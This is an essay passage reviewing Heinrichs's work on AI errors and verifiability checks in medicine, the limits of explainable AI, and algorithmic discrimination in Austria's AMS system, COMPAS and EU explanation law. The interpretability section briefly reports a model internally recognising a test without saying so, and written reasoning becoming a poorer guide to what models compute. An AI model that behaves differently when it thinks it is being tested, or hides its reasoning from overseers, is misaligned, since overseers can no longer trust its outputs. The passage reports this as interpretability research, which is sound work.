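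They do hold developers, doctors and hospitals responsible for ordinary errors that better testing would have caught, and for ignoring the known possibility of strange ones. Patients may have to learn about that possibility before they consent. They also recommend compensation schemes that pay victims without first identifying a culprit, because medical systems usually involve several institutions, which makes blame even harder to assign. Their position is less pessimistic than that of *Your evidence?*, where Heinrichs and Eickhoff concluded that nobody could assign responsibility in the conventional way. The compensation schemes are the most practical of their proposals, because an injured patient needs the money whether or not strange errors weaken anyone's justification.

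### Predictions the user can check

Verifiability is meant to help people notice when a system is failing, which would be useful if nobody can say beforehand how it will fail. Patil and Heinrichs proposed it in a paper dated 4 March 2022, ten months before the one on strange error. PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science, lists the 2022 paper as a preprint.

They call explainable AI a basically correct approach but doubt it will be enough. They cite the possible loss of accuracy and the growth of the models. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion parameters, its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and by the time they wrote, the largest model had 1.75 trillion. They expect models of that size to be difficult if not impossible to explain, even to experts. Explanations already overload the people who read them, and some are not robust. Even a simple model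 can be complicated to interpret. In one study that predicted schizophrenia symptoms from brain scans, researchers could interpret the result in terms of whole brain networks or single connections within them.

Patil and Heinrichs also find the demand for explanations ironic. Expert systems, an older kind of AI, disappointed people in the 1980s partly because specialists could not describe how they reached their own decisions, and now people expect machines to explain themselves in ways that people cannot. They warn that a requirement to explain could slow the development of AI, although Heinrichs and Eickhoff had asked regulators for such a requirement two years earlier.

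Patil and Heinrichs propose an alternative in which a deep network turns a brain scan into a latent representation, a compressed internal description, and uses it to predict whether the patient has Alzheimer's disease as well as the patient's age and sex. The doctor uses the program because she cannot check the Alzheimer's prediction, but she knows the patient's age and sex, which the network's input data do not state. If the network predicts that a 71-year-old woman is a 45-year-old man, the doctor has a reason to doubt its Alzheimer's prediction. If it predicts age and sex correctly, this "in a way" verifies the Alzheimer's prediction, though they stress that it is no proof.

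They suggest two further uses. If developers suspect that a system is biased by sex, they can make sex one of the predictions to check. And if they know of a confounder, something irrelevant that could distort the predictions, such as the make of the scanner, they can train the network to be unable to predict it. A method called Fader Networks already does something similar for images. The network passes the check if it predicts the confounder no better than chance.

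These two uses conflict. A network that can tell a patient's sex from the scan has information about sex in the representation it uses to predict Alzheimer's. A correct answer about sex therefore doesn't rule out bias, and may even indicate how bias could get in. Testing for bias would require comparing how often the Alzheimer's prediction is right for women and for men.

Patil and Heinrichs acknowledge that different diseases will need different checks, and they cannot say which. They also concede that badly chosen checks would make the idea a gimmick, and that additional tasks that do not suit the shared representation could make the main prediction less accurate. The system also remains opaque, but they reply that opacity may be unsolvable, in which case verifiability is a way to cope with it.

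### When a passed check means something

Invented figures can illustrate how much a doctor could learn from a check. Suppose the Alzheimer's prediction is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the age check passes for 95% of those 900 and 60% of the other 100.

| | Main prediction right | Main prediction wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 855 | 60 | 93% |
| Check fails | 45 | 40 | 53% |

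A pass raises the doctor's confidence only from 90% to about 93%, but a failure lowers it to about 53%, so the check is most useful as a warning. If it passed for 95% of patients in both groups, 855 of the 950 who passed would have a correct main prediction. That is still 90%, so the doctor would learn nothing from the check.

This is a problem for the reason Patil and Heinrichs give for relying on checks. They acknowledge that the system could be wrong in all its predictions at once, but say that this would be very unlikely if the predictions were "somewhat independent" of each other. Indeed, if the predictions of Alzheimer's, age and sex are each wrong 10% of the time, and independently, all three are wrong for only one patient in a thousand. But the doctor wants to know how likely the Alzheimer's prediction is to be wrong *after* she has seen that the other two are right. If the errors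 are independent, that chance is still 10%, because a check is informative only if it tends to fail when the main prediction fails.

Two checks are more useful together when they fail independently. Suppose a sex check has the same pass rates as the age check, and that the two fail independently within each group of patients. If both pass, confidence rises to about 96%, and if both fail, it falls to about 12%. If the two always passed or failed together, the second would add nothing.

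The shared representation gives some reason to expect the right kind of dependence. If a patient moves in the scanner and blurs the image, the representation will probably be poor and all the predictions will suffer. But if the error arises later, in the step from the representation to the diagnosis, the predicted age and sex can be correct and give false reassurance. Similarly, a network might correctly report that a stop sign is red and has eight sides, yet classify it as a speed limit sign. Each check would pass, and only someone who knew that speed limit signs are not red octagons would notice the problem. Checks whose answers have a known connection with the main answer might therefore catch more strange errors than age and sex do.

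Age may be a particularly awkward choice of check for Alzheimer's. The disease shrinks the brain, as ageing does, so a network could overestimate a patient's age because she is ill. The check would then fail for some patients whose diagnosis is correct.

Patil and Heinrichs suggest that a second program could turn the results of the checks into a level of confidence, and note that it would have to learn from past cases with a reliable diagnosis. Developers would need the same cases to replace the example's 95% and 60% with real figures.

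### Have explanation methods reached their limits?

By 2024, Heinrichs was describing the dispute over explanation more than taking a side in it. In their commentary, Raz and colleagues, including Heinrichs, saw a growing gap between the demand from regulators and ethicists that AI be explainable to count as trustworthy and the way people actually design and adopt the systems.

Researchers have since tested the forecast that explanation would reach its limits, mostly on language models. Two leading teams have given up the most ambitious version of interpretability research. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering networks to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of its models fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team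 priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons for looking inside models go beyond the failure of explanation. Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models misbehaved, and this often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time. Looking inside is also more urgent because the models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out the steps.

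One tool for doing so translates a model's internal states into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal states represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

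Other researchers think networks were never as tangled as they looked. The usual view was that single neurons, the units of a network, respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from October 2026, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. However, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

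Both sides could be right, because people can understand each part of a model without understanding the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grows about twentyfold. This supports Patil and Heinrichs's worry about size, even if someone can describe every neuron.

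Researchers can also easily mistake what a part of a model does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features, or patterns of internal activity, that both appeared to stand for "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect, because it mainly served to write numerical colour codes in computer programs. The researchers found that looking at what each feature influences later in the model's computation helped to tell such pairs apart, but they call the problem "far from solved".

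So the forecast has held up for complete explanations of the largest models, while partial explanations have become more useful than Patil and Heinrichs expected. A program that reads brain scans may also be far smaller than the models they had in mind. Cammarata retrained an early image network with an improved design and found it legible throughout, in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. But its neurons respond to things like cars and dogs, which people already have names for. A neuron in a diagnostic network might respond just as consistently to a pattern that no radiologist has described, and the doctor would still have to find out whether that pattern is related to the disease.

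## Court risk scores and job-seeker rankings

Patil and Heinrichs suggested using an extra prediction to notice sex bias in a medical system. In *Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022, published online in 2021), Heinrichs considers whether such bias amounts to discrimination in the systems that courts, employers and public agencies use. He rejects the general claim, made by writers such as Virginia Eubanks, that automated decisions intensify discrimination. He thinks people who make this claim often treat the word "discrimination" as if it could settle a moral argument by itself.

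### Discrimination as a verdict

Heinrichs starts from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 definition of discrimination. Under this definition, discriminating against someone means treating them less favourably than others because they belong to a different *socially salient* group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race and sex define such groups but eye colour does not, so an employer who hires only green-eyed applicants does not discriminate, though the practice may still be wrong.

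The philosopher Frej Thomsen had already objected that this leaves out people mistreated because of an unusual trait. Heinrichs adds the case of a swimwear maker that turns down men who apply to model its bikinis. Their sex is a salient trait, but hardly anyone would call the rejection discrimination. Heinrichs thinks no link between a job and a trait is purely factual, including the one between modeling bikinis and being a woman. An employer who rejects a disabled applicant because the workplace would need costly changes can also cite facts, but they hardly justify the rejection, because people expect employers to go to some expense.

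Heinrichs therefore drops social salience and adds a fourth condition. In his version, X discriminates against Y in some respect if and only if:

1. X treats Y differently from Z, or from how X would treat Z;
2. the treatment is disadvantageous to Y, or X believes that it is;
3. the explanation is that Y and Z belong to different groups, or that X believes they do;
4. the treatment does not accord with an established weighting of the relevant ethical concerns.

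These concerns include justice, avoiding harm, respect for self-determination, and any others specific to the area of life. An established weighting is a settled view of how much each concern counts against the others. In hiring, for example, an employer can claim a right to give the job to anyone, and an applicant can claim a right to be judged on qualifications. Once people have concluded that the applicant's claim matters more, they can call it discrimination when an employer rejects someone for a trait unrelated to the job.

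Heinrichs holds that discrimination is always wrong, because the fourth condition already includes the judgment that the act is wrong, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen holds that it is bad only when it makes people worse off. On Heinrichs's view, people therefore cannot show that an act is wrong by calling it discrimination. They first have to say which balance it violates. Nor can they weigh non-discrimination against, say, efficiency, since the balance must already take efficiency into account. Heinrichs also stops looking for one feature that makes all discrimination wrong. The relevant feature may be harm in one case and disrespect or a lost opportunity in another.

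Any trait defines a group, including shoe size or the lack of a diploma, so the third condition excludes very little once the salience requirement is dropped. The fourth condition therefore has to rule out most cases that aren't discrimination. An employer who rejects unqualified applicants meets the first three conditions, and avoids the charge of discrimination only because the settled balance allows the rejection.

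### Sorting job seekers in Austria

Heinrichs applies the definition to an algorithm of the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment agency. The algorithm estimated people's chances on the labour market from traits including sex, age, nationality, education and health, and sorted them into three groups. People in group A probably needed no help, people in group B might benefit from retraining, and the agency deemed people in group C unemployable. The agency wanted to spend its limited money where support would make a difference, mostly on group B. The developers' documentation showed that at least some of the models gave women and disabled people a negative weight. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, called the system discriminatory. The agency's director, Johannes Kopf, called such objections unfounded.

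Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone with less than a 25% chance of finding work goes into group C. The program gives a man 28% and a woman who is otherwise identical 23%. This meets the first three conditions, because the program treats her differently, she loses most of the support he will get, and the difference is explained by her sex, which the program uses as an input. A woman whom the negative weight moved from group A to group B would not meet all three, because she would get more help than a comparable man. The agency and its critics could agree that the woman in group C meets these conditions and still disagree about whether she suffered discrimination.

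Their dispute concerns the fourth condition. In Heinrichs's reconstruction, the agency holds that spending public money on futile measures is unfair to people whom support would help, while the critics hold that the system clearly violates Austrian and European anti-discrimination rules. They disagree partly about how much past injustice and present disadvantage should count. If employers have been passing over women, even an accurate forecast will lead the agency to give some of those women less help. Heinrichs concludes that the question of discrimination is open until people agree on how to weigh these considerations, and that the algorithm has merely made clear that they need to debate it. Someone still has to decide whether the agency may use the system in the meantime.

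The Austrian authorities decided the matter on other grounds. The Public Employment Service (AMS) had planned to introduce its algorithm nationwide at the start of 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020 because it saw no sufficient legal basis. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court sided with the agency in December 2020, but a higher court ordered a fresh review. The agency won again on 1 September 2025 because its advisers made the final decision and could override the algorithm.

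The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound adds that the ruling supports its continued use. The agency had to delete everything connected with it in autumn 2020, losing work worth about 2.5 million euros, and Kopf has ruled out reviving it, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The case was about data protection, so it did not settle whether the negative weight for women was discriminatory.

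### When the settled balance is unjust

The definition creates a difficulty for people whom the settled balance itself treats unfairly, as one of Heinrichs's own examples shows. For a long time, German churches and their charities could require job applicants to share their faith. In April 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that they may do so only where the nature of the job makes it necessary. Heinrichs comments that a practice which had not counted as discrimination now does, although not all German courts have accepted the new balance. His account therefore implies that a church charity did not discriminate against an applicant it rejected for her beliefs a generation ago.

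Heinrichs can answer that she loses only the use of the word "discrimination". She could still have complained that the rejection harmed her or denied her an opportunity without good reason, and on his view the moral argument always rests on such reasons. But reformers usually call a practice discriminatory before most people agree with them. By his definition, someone who said this about racially segregated schools while most of society approved of them would have been wrong until opinion changed.

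Heinrichs's definition of discrimination can also make the wrong person guilty of it. In a society that has settled that men have first claim to well-paid jobs, an employer might give such a job to a woman over an equally qualified man because she thinks women have waited long enough. The employer has then treated the man differently, to his disadvantage, because of his sex and against the established balance. This meets all four conditions, and since Heinrichs considers discrimination always wrong, it follows that she acted wrongly. Some people might criticise her choice, but surely not because it went against an unjust consensus.

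Heinrichs writes elsewhere that discrimination wrongs someone through an "inappropriate balancing" of ethical concerns. This wording would avoid both results, because a balance can be established and still be inappropriate. But it would also undermine what he says about Austria, because if the appropriate balance is what matters, the critics may have been right to call the system discriminatory even though the agency disagreed. A smaller change would be to let victims appeal to their society's more general principles, such as equality before the law, which unjust practices often violate. That helps only where a society accepts such principles.

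### Where opacity makes discrimination worse

Heinrichs thinks that AI can worsen discrimination where people have already settled the balance. Epistemic opacity can then keep them from noticing that a system violates that balance.

Sometimes outsiders do not know which traits a system uses. Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe (now Equivant), to rate a defendant's risk of committing further crimes. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of bias against black people, and the company replied that ProPublica had made statistical errors. Heinrichs argues that nobody can assess either claim, because the company does not fully disclose how it calculates the score. He finds this hardly acceptable in such an important area.

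A system can also use a proxy, a permitted trait that correlates closely with a protected one. An organisation that may not select people by sex can look for another trait that has the same effect. Large datasets make proxies easier to find, and opacity makes their use harder to detect. Proxies can also be unintentional, for example when a profile based on postcodes overlaps with one based on ethnicity. The researcher Solon Barocas argued that when people use proxies on purpose, data mining is only a tool for those who want to discriminate. Heinrichs replies that a tool that makes them more effective does aggravate discrimination.

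The fault may also lie in the training data, which developers often keep to themselves. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program for managing patients' health. It was meant to predict patients' health needs, but it predicted their costs instead. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, so even an accurate forecast of costs underestimated their needs.

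Heinrichs argues that people judging such systems first need an open debate about which traits nobody may use in a given context. Then they need to know which traits a system uses, how its developers collected the data, what they trained it to predict, and how each trait influences the result. The doctor with the Parkinson's prediction instead had to relate one result to her other findings about one patient, in time to decide on a treatment. A parliament or an equality body can take months and does not need an explanation of every score, but it has to know how the system treats groups of people. Such bodies also cannot rely on accuracy as much as she can, since the Austrian forecasts could have been accurate and still have violated the balance.

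Heinrichs distinguishes systems that are opaque only because of something like a trade secret from those that are opaque because they are complex. He closes by stressing the importance of explainable AI, but his examples mostly support a duty to disclose. Equivant could publish its formula. The health program's developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and a simple linear model trained on costs would have had the same fault. Explainable AI is most clearly needed to detect proxies inside complex models, where even the developers may not know what the model relies on.

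### Finding discrimination from outside

ProPublica did not have the COMPAS formula either. It compared defendants' scores with what they later did, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. The company replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Both statements can be true of the same system, as these invented figures illustrate:

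| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in group A, where more people reoffend. Establishing these figures doesn't require looking inside the model, so Heinrichs goes too far when he says that the accusation cannot be assessed. The figures don't settle which of the two percentages should matter more, which is a question about the ethical balance. Heinrichs partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the COMPAS debate is mainly about whether the effect on particular groups is acceptable. COMPAS therefore resembles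 the Austrian dispute more than his classification suggests.

The third condition requires knowing why the groups fare differently, and outcome figures do not show this. An auditor who can run a program on altered cases can find out more. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes a test that changes only the race entry in each case and compares the predictions. For one group, 28 of 10,949 predictions by a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, changed, so the model evidently made little direct use of race. But a system that used postcodes as a proxy for race could pass the same test, because the test leaves the postcode unchanged.

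*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that audits have usually revealed bias only after systems had been in use for years, and that checking a complex model in advance is often intractable. It proposes monitors that run alongside a system and raise an alarm once the evidence of unfairness is strong enough. Someone still has to define what counts as unfair. Auditors also need good data, and Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the health program only because they had unusually good access to its data.

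Heinrichs also accepts Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 argument that human decisions are often opaque too, and that algorithms can help expose discrimination. In one of their examples, managers unconsciously underrate women. A program given each employee's sex can detect that these ratings are a poor guide to women's performance and use women's past sales instead. Without that information, it would repeat the managers' bias.

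The Austrian system was also fairly easy to inspect because it used what Kopf described as regression calculations. Critics could object to the negative weight for women because the documentation described it. They would have had no such number to challenge if an adviser had quietly expected less of women.

This is why Heinrichs finds it only superficially paradoxical to collect more personal data to fight discrimination. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, similarly lets companies and authorities use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. But it places no obligation to look for bias on those who merely use an AI system.

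### The right to an explanation in EU law

People rejected by a system can rarely commission an audit, but they may be able to demand an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. A Vienna court asked how much more she could demand. Its expert wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and her value for each factor.

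In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse anyone from explaining it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that invokes trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

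The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Austrian job seekers might therefore have had no such right, since the agency's advisers made the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*, consolidated text) is broader in this respect. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

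It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and it does not specify whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A job seeker sorted by an older system may therefore have to wait until 2030.

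Both rights are designed for individuals, whereas Heinrichs is concerned with public deliberation. If the woman in Vienna learned that a higher income would have got her the contract, she could contest the decision, but she would not know whether the system rated women lower in general. Another provision of the amended AI Act comes closer to what he asks for. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documentation about AI systems through market surveillance authorities if they need it for their work. They could use it to investigate how a system treats whole groups, including people who never suspected it had disadvantaged them.
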